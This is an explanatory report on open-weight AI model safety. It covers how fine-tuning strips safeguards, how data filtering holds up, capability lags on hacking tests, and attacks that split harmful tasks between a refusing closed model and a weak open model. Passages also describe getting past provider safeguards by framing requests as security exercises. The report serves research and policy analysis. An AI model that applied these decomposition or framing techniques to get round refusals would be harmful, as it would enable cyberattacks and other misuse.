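Developers who can't control a model after release can try to make the safeguards in its weights harder to remove. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and they usually measure it by how much hostile fine-tuning a safeguard survives. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the model still refuses after an attack. Others, known as unlearning, try to erase dangerous knowledge from the model.

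These methods have done badly when people other than their inventors test them. Inventors often report that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but Casper and colleagues found that in independent tests the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse such protections. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that two recent defences against hostile fine-tuning were weak against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

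### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more promising approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons filtered out.

The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

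O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice biology questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A model can score 46% on the standard version of this test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

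The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't remove their protection either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing defences, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

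The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filters also removed many harmless documents, which may have caused subtler damage that such tests could miss. The models were too weak to show how much ability frontier models would lose from filtering. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the standard biology questions, and they did not train any of the models to hold a conversation.

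OpenAI had less success with filtering. It had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test this, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well on biology. One possible reason is that a model trained on half of a large body of biology text may still learn most of what is in it. Casper and colleagues conclude only that the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it.

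Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise technical knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data. It has worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on specific facts. Hacking is harder to address because a model needs much of the same knowledge to defend a computer as to attack one. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

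### Putting the knowledge back

A user can also supply a filtered model's missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from doing so, but only until the team also fine-tuned them. No combination of defences they tested withstood both attacks together.

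How much a search tool helps an attacker who uses a filtered model depends on what the model adds to the documents it finds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues reply that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than a model that understands the subject. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

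An attacker can also train the knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100.

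That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked with a biology dataset from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. Collecting it may therefore be a much bigger obstacle than paying for computing power, but researchers don't yet know how much effort an attacker would have to put into a dataset for the fine-tuning to work.

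Filtering offers much less protection when the missing data is easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models and have preferred filtering as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences and restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took at most about $80 of computing time.

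Filtering may work better on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the loss of ability and the effort needed to restore it both grew with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw a similar trend with medical knowledge, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Other teams had removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, which did less harm to the model's other abilities. With this filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine.

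In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data, and after every 50 ordinary steps they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train the model on for it to match an unfiltered one.

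| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

General ability fell only slightly, although it fell more in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The trend is encouraging, but 2 million tokens is very little text. O'Brien and colleagues used about 150 times as much in their attack, though on larger models and with a different measure of recovery. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, the suppressed models ended up no worse at medical questions than models trained with token filtering alone.

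All the models in these filtering experiments had fewer than 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. The results are good evidence that filtering makes misuse harder, but not that it would stop a well-funded team with the right data.

### What can travel with the weights

The only safeguards included in every copy of a model are its refusals and the gaps in its knowledge. Refusals mainly stop people who neither modify the model nor download a version with the refusals removed. Gaps in knowledge can also delay a skilled attacker for as long as it takes to find the missing material.

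Developers can release classifiers alongside a model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can choose not to use them. Tse and colleagues still consider these classifiers useful because they help to prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers a starting point for their own safeguards.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its own customers, check their identities and ban them, but an attacker can choose another host or run the model privately. Running the largest models privately takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues think that misuse of frontier open-weight models will mostly come from well-resourced groups. That barrier will fall as hardware improves or as smaller models reach the same level of ability.

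Fixes to an open-weight model don't reliably reach its users either, since the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that would be harder to find while the closed developer was monitoring them.

Some researchers train a model so that a dangerous skill sits in one separate part of its weights, which the developer can cut out before publication. The developer could then publish the rest and offer the complete model to trusted users through an API. As with filtered training data, an attacker would have to rebuild what is missing, but trusted users would still have access to the skill. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models. Others propose to encrypt the weights so that a model runs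 only with the developer's authorisation. This would remove much of the freedom that makes open weights useful, and nobody has yet demonstrated it at frontier scale.

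## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can remove most of its safeguards, so the safeguards on closed models keep a dangerous ability from attackers mainly until an open-weight model has it too. Researchers measure this delay as the capability lag, which is the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same test.

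### One model, several lags

The length of the lag depends on which closed model and which dates are compared. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model attacked three simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's closed one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights on 4 November. The lag ends in October for an attacker willing to use Moonshot's own service, and in November for one who wants to retrain the model or run it privately.

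The length of the delay also depends on which closed model it is measured from. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of defenders. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on it in hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview could have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's networks, the delay should be measured from April.

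The lag is much shorter on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on that index was Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September.

| Start of the count | End of the count | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 9 June (hacking) | Kimi K3.1 Pro announced, 24 October | 137 days |
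| Mythos 5, 9 June (hacking) | Weights published, 4 November | 148 days |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April (hacking, if it would have matched) | Weights published, 4 November | 211 days |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September (general ability) | Weights published, 4 November | 64 days |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September (general ability) | Raschka's article, 3 December | 93 days |

Raschka reports both of the last two figures. The first is the lag on the day the weights were released. The second is how long before 3 December a closed model had first reached the ability level of the best open-weight model available on that date. The second figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the lag is smallest when measured at release.

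Small differences in score can change the lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the best closed model. A closed model had already reached 323 on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 14 points lower, matching Ergo, its lag at release would have been 148 days, which is 84 days longer than it was.

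All these counts start from a closed model's release or announcement, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

### The measurements so far

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both cover hacking. CAISI (2026) compared one open-weight model with closed ones on hacking and overall ability. Epoch AI tracks general ability with an index that combines many results into one score.

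| Source and date | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking (internal tests) | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
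| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Task length is one reason for the spread. AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. A technically minded person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

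The lag was longer on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a non-frontier closed model released seven months earlier.

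AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It is also hard to tell why a model stalls on a range, since it may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going.

The measured gap also depends on the test date, because open-weight models can improve a great deal while falling further behind the best closed models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had sharply raised closed-model performance in spring 2026. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, further than GLM-5.2 had, but the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

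Open-weight models can trail the frontier by more or less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind in hacking. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have caused some of Kimi's larger gap in hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before release.

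These numbers show no clear trend. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and July 2026 and have since "broadly held". On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI also found open-weight models about seven months behind at judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, so a single figure for the lag leaves out a lot of variation.

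### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI built harder networks for its December tests. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 never got past step 21.

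Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. A model with a 50% success rate has about a 17% chance of succeeding in three or fewer of ten attempts. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences in ability, and such differences could move the estimated lag by months.

AISI's third network has no planted route, and a security review found no known way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed on it in all 12 of their attempts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat this network, which is AISI's hardest range. No open-weight model has matched them, so the lag on this network can't be measured yet.

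None of the networks has people or software actively defending it. A model does not need to avoid detection, because nobody responds to alerts and triggering one carries no penalty. Most of the networks are also guaranteed to have a workable attack path, because the designers built one in. The December networks had no cloud services, and AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that ExploitBench measures.

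Despite these omissions, the estimated lag may be about right, because both models in each comparison face the same easy conditions. The tests provide little evidence about whether either model could break into a real bank, but they do suggest that a model anyone can download could break into a small, poorly watched network.

The comparisons also leave out the closed models' safeguards. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's customers get it. Kimi refused none of the tasks. An ordinary attacker in November would have faced classifiers and account checks when using a closed model, but no obstacles when using an open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have been the most useful hacking model available to that attacker, even though it was months behind in ability.

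### Biology

Comparable measurements in biology are scarce, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. This estimate is rough and covers one model at one point in time. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. OpenAI's comparison of its fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 covered biology in more detail, but it was designed to inform one release decision and did not estimate a lag.

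There is very little evidence on whether unguarded models trail guarded ones in biology by four months or by twelve. If Amodei is right that biological defences take years to build, the length of the delay matters especially there.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", in which defenders who can use the best closed models can act before the same abilities are available without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026. It judged that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and limited the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

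Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the defenders with access. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

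This is good evidence that early access speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it prevents attacks, because nobody knows how many of the 423 bugs an attacker would have found or could have used.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and by the end of September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their employer, Anthropic, has an interest in showing that its restrictions were useful and that a competitor's model is dangerous. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

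A head start helps only people who install fixes in time. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months, and a hospital takes two months to install each update. The hospital will have installed any fix released in the first three months by the time the open-weight model catches up. If a fix comes out at the end of the fourth month, attackers with the open-weight model have a month to use the flaw against the hospital. Even an early fix doesn't protect an old machine that is never updated.

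Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the fix can reveal the flaw. Open-source developers often publish a fix before they ship it to users, and security researchers call this delay the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take rare expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

Several months later, a downloadable model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it the information that was public when Mozilla released each of six Firefox versions between 17 September and 26 October. The model produced a working attack on all six. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The time limit was 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12.

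The $1,000 figure excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues, of Epoch AI, spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome but failed to compromise it. They caution that better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

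During the delay, early access to closed models leads to more fixes, but until a public fix reaches users, anyone with GLM-5.3 could use it to attack them. Mozilla and Google now ship updates every week, but in the study the model needed less than two days to develop such an attack. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to get them to users faster. Mozilla has also repaired a previously unknown flaw that a research team reported to it first, which should make later attacks of the same kind harder.

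Defenders therefore have the most time to deal with flaws they find and fix before a comparable open-weight model exists. For flaws they find later, they have only as long as a fix takes to reach users, and the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones don't add to that time.

### Whether attackers simply switch

Refusing a request on a closed model may achieve little if the attacker can download a capable open-weight one. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made this case in June 2026, when the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. The newsletter took the warning to mean that governments no longer thought they could keep offensive abilities in friendly hands. It argued that organisations should therefore focus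 on preparing, whatever Anthropic does with Mythos.

Some sceptics doubt that the models matter so much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. It also mentions a security company, Aisle, that claims its own system beats Mythos on several tests. On this view, the alternatives are already so good that an open-weight release adds little risk and a closed model's safeguards add little protection.

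Others object that restricting models hurts defenders. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed laboratories shouldn't control them. Project Glasswing could help Mozilla, but a volunteer maintaining a widely used program alone wasn't entitled to its help. That volunteer can use GLM-5.3, as can everyone else, including attackers.

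The reply to the argument that attackers can switch to open-weight models is that switching usually means waiting, paying more or accepting a weaker model. The evidence is stronger for some of these obstacles than for others.

The delay has probably reduced harm, if only because Mozilla and other Glasswing members fixed flaws in the meantime. It protects least against a patient attacker with a particular target, such as a state intelligence service, and more against criminals who depend on flaws that are new or still widespread. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 added little to the delay because the company held back the weights for only two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

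Price is a much weaker obstacle, because open-weight models are often cheaper. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Faisal reports that each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the December tests cost around $42.

Those prices are for using someone else's computers. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so running it privately takes expensive hardware. That would be a serious barrier if the companies hosting these models blocked misuse, but so far researchers have met little resistance. Z.AI said it had equipped GLM-5.3 with systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, yet Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguard from Z.AI or any other provider. They had presented the task as a security exercise,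 and an attacker could do the same. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Hardware will also matter less in the longer run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

Lower ability is the best-supported obstacle to switching from closed models to open-weight ones. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on the network that the GPT-6 models beat. An attacker who needs that level of skill can't get it from an open-weight model today, so the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models still restrict abilities that have no open substitute. Open-weight models can already attack a small company network, however, so attackers can use them in place of Mythos 5 when its safeguards block such an attack. AISI expects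 open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed frontier during 2027.

The argument that people can switch to an open-weight model when a closed one refuses is strong for abilities that open-weight models already have and weak for newer ones. It does not apply to people who would never switch. Some misuse comes from people who ask the chatbot they already use, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. The number of these people who would otherwise have caused serious harm is unknown.

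### Lambert's second thoughts

The safeguards on Mythos Preview gained valuable time only if releasing it without them in April would have done great damage. Critics of the restrictions doubt that it would have. Epoch AI's review of Mythos mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as a closed model with safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophe may show either that such abilities are less dangerous than Anthropic feared or that the safeguards worked.

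An unguarded model is a better test, and Lambert tried to use GLM-5.3 as one. In early autumn he wrote that the model had crossed the threshold set by Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but one that looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

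Within weeks, there was a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", including flaws in widely used software, and a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He collected the warnings he had been arguing against, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". He still thought such language was exaggerated and largely stood by what he had written, though he admitted he was nervous about it.

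He did withdraw the word "fine", or at least doubt it, because he now expected an expensive and forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. Commenting on Epoch AI's Firefox result, he noted that an attacker who has found an exploit still has to set up a website, get victims to visit it, and profit from what the attack yields.

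The events of October don't prove either side right. Disclosed vulnerabilities could surge because attackers are finding more flaws or because defenders are using the same models to find them, and Lambert reads the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. He also warns that another theft from a cryptocurrency firm is weak evidence about AI, because these firms have a long history of thefts. His original evidence, a month without visible disaster, was also inconclusive, since intruders often try to stay hidden and a skilled group may need more than a month to build a new model into its work.

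Even if Lambert was right in September, the delay helped. An acceleration in attacks means more break-ins each month, and holding it back from April to August gave Mozilla and others time to fix flaws that attackers could otherwise have exploited. His argument mainly weakens the claim that those months averted a catastrophe.

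## Splitting a task between a guarded model and an unguarded one

An attacker whose open-weight model is too weak for a task may be able to use a closed model for the difficult part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this approach in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The closed model does the difficult but harmless parts and a weak open-weight model does the easy but harmful ones, so the attacker never has to break the closed model's safeguards.

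The main example is a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which someone might slip into a public software project and exploit later. Writing a good program is difficult, but closed models do it routinely. Adding the flaw takes much less skill, but closed models refuse to do it.

### The threat model

Jones and colleagues describe the attack as a sequence of turns. The attacker has a set of models, M. On turn n, the attacker picks a model m from M and a prompt x, and gets back an output o = m(x). A record, τ, lists every model, prompt and output from earlier turns. A test, r, gives r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful result the attacker wants and r(o) = 0 if it is not. The attacker is then a rule, a, for choosing the next step:

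a(M, τ, r) = (x, m)

The attack succeeds as soon as an output passes the test, and fails if none has passed after N turns. If M contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse. Adding models helps the attacker only if the models have different strengths.

The result is meaningful only if the attacker's abilities are limited. Otherwise, someone who can already write the flawed program could ask any model to copy it. The copy would pass the test, so every model that can repeat text would count as dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore consider two kinds of attacker: one who wants to automate the work and must fix a single strategy in advance, and one whose task is beyond human ability. They mainly study the first. A good programmer could write many of the flawed programs by hand, so the experiments mostly show what an attacker could do in bulk with little manual work.

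In the version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, Jones and colleagues also define "safe". A model is safe for a task if it can't accomplish that task on its own, which is roughly what developers test. They decided against defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful outputs. A simple spell-checker would fail that standard because it corrects harmful text, and a new frontier model could pass it even if its harmless answers gave users of today's open-weight models unprecedented abilities.

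### The insecure-code experiment

The researchers had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems and suggest three possible security flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. They paired each of three closed models (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) with each of five open-weight models. The Claude model wrote the program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the open-weight model then edited the program to add it. GPT-4 judged the results, and a case counted as a success only if the program worked and contained the flaw.

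Jones and colleagues also tested each model alone, once with a single request and once with the same two steps. The two-step test shows whether any improvement comes from the extra model or just from splitting the task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Open-weight model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
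| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 3 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 17 | 42 | 40 | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 31 |

None of the Claude models succeeded in more than 3% of cases alone, because they nearly always refused. In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B and Opus succeeded in 43% of cases when combined, while each succeeded in at most about 3% on its own.

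The case for two safe models being dangerous together depends mostly on Llama 2 70B, with some support from Llama 2 7B. Mistral 7B and Opus scored highest, but Mistral 7B managed 24% unaided, so it was hardly a safe model for this task. Mixtral gained nothing from Haiku and only six points from Opus, and each of those figures has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Llama 2 13B barely improved with any partner and did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B. Refusals may account for some of the low scores, since Jones and colleagues found only that most of the open-weight models nearly always responded.

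Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk will grow as both kinds of model improve. Opus was the best partner for four of the five open-weight models, but its advantage over Haiku was usually small compared with the advantage of having any Claude model. A more capable open-weight model can gain less from a partner, as Mixtral did, because it can already do more alone.

In a second experiment, the researchers paired OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which refuses to produce nudity, with the older open-weight Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often produces unrealistic pictures. They labelled the images themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. On three sets of 100 requests, the pair made a realistic explicit image that matched the description 14%, 30% and 54% of the time. Either model alone did so at most 4%, 2% and 12% of the time. The effect therefore doesn't depend on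 using GPT-4 as the judge.

### Automated splitting

Some harmful tasks have no obvious harmless part that a person could separate out. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The closed model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the original task using those solutions as worked examples.

On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with help from Opus. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 2% to 4–6%, depending on which Claude model helped. These gains are much smaller than the best ones in the insecure-code experiment, perhaps because a related example is less useful than a finished program that needs one change.

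Claude 3 Haiku's results suggest that splitting can sometimes work without a second model. Haiku succeeded 4% of the time when asked directly and 11% when it proposed and solved the related tasks itself. It reached 13% with Opus as its helper, so most of the improvement came from splitting the task.

The researchers also tested political manipulation, with GPT-4 simulating the people whose opinions the attacker wanted to change. Combining Mistral 7B with Opus raised success by 5% when the messages had to influence one simulated person and by 33% when they had to influence two at once. This fits the idea that adding a strong model helps more on harder tasks, but nobody checked whether real people would react as the simulated people did.

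Jones and colleagues consider their methods weak and think attackers could improve on them, for example by having the open-weight model query the closed one repeatedly. An attacker can also combine the models through training, as *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) does, or use several versions of the same model.

The language models in these experiments all date from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the coding and hacking tasks. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge those tasks because experts would have cost too much for 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Even many judging errors probably would not erase a jump from 3% to 43%, but they might erase Mixtral's six-point gain. The researchers also did not try hard to jailbreak the closed models, so a jailbreak might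 have worked better than splitting on some tasks.

### Why checking single answers can't guarantee safety

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter, however good, can guarantee safety by judging one answer at a time. Any complex text can be broken into pieces, and a user can ask for each piece in a separate conversation and put them together elsewhere. A filter that checks only one piece can't detect what the user will build from it. To rule out every forbidden combination, it would have to block pieces that are harmless and useful on their own.

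In the extreme case, a filter allows only two possible answers. A user could treat one as 0 and the other as 1, and have the model reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, where several robots together poison a person by each doing something that seems innocent.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows the structure and what to ask for. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help, because anyone who knows how to arrange them into the text already has it. The binary example also assumes that the model follows instructions without errors and that no filter on the requests detects what the user is doing. Jones and colleagues' attacker needs less knowledge, because the weak model can propose the pieces and assemble them. The weak model will also produce the openly harmful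 pieces, so not every piece has to be harmless.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by what the attacker learns over a whole series of answers. Suppose a question has one dangerous correct answer. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in that answer before talking to the model and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leaked information is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

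If an attacker's confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90%, the gain is about 1.98 units with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the gain is only about 0.02 units because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

If a defence keeps the expected leak from each answer below some limit ε, k answers can leak up to kε in total, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. The more questions an attacker can ask, the lower the limit for each answer has to be. One defence gives the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst possible answer would leak 2 units and the limit is 0.1, the model can answer only 5% of the time, even for harmless users.

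Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general trade-off between limiting leaks and informing harmless users. Limiting leaks withholds a lot from harmless users when they want the same knowledge as attackers, but may withhold little when they want something different. The guarantee assumes that the developer can identify the dangerous questions, knows what attackers may already believe, and can calculate the worst leak any request could cause. No developer can do this for a general chatbot, so the proof is mainly useful for describing the problem.

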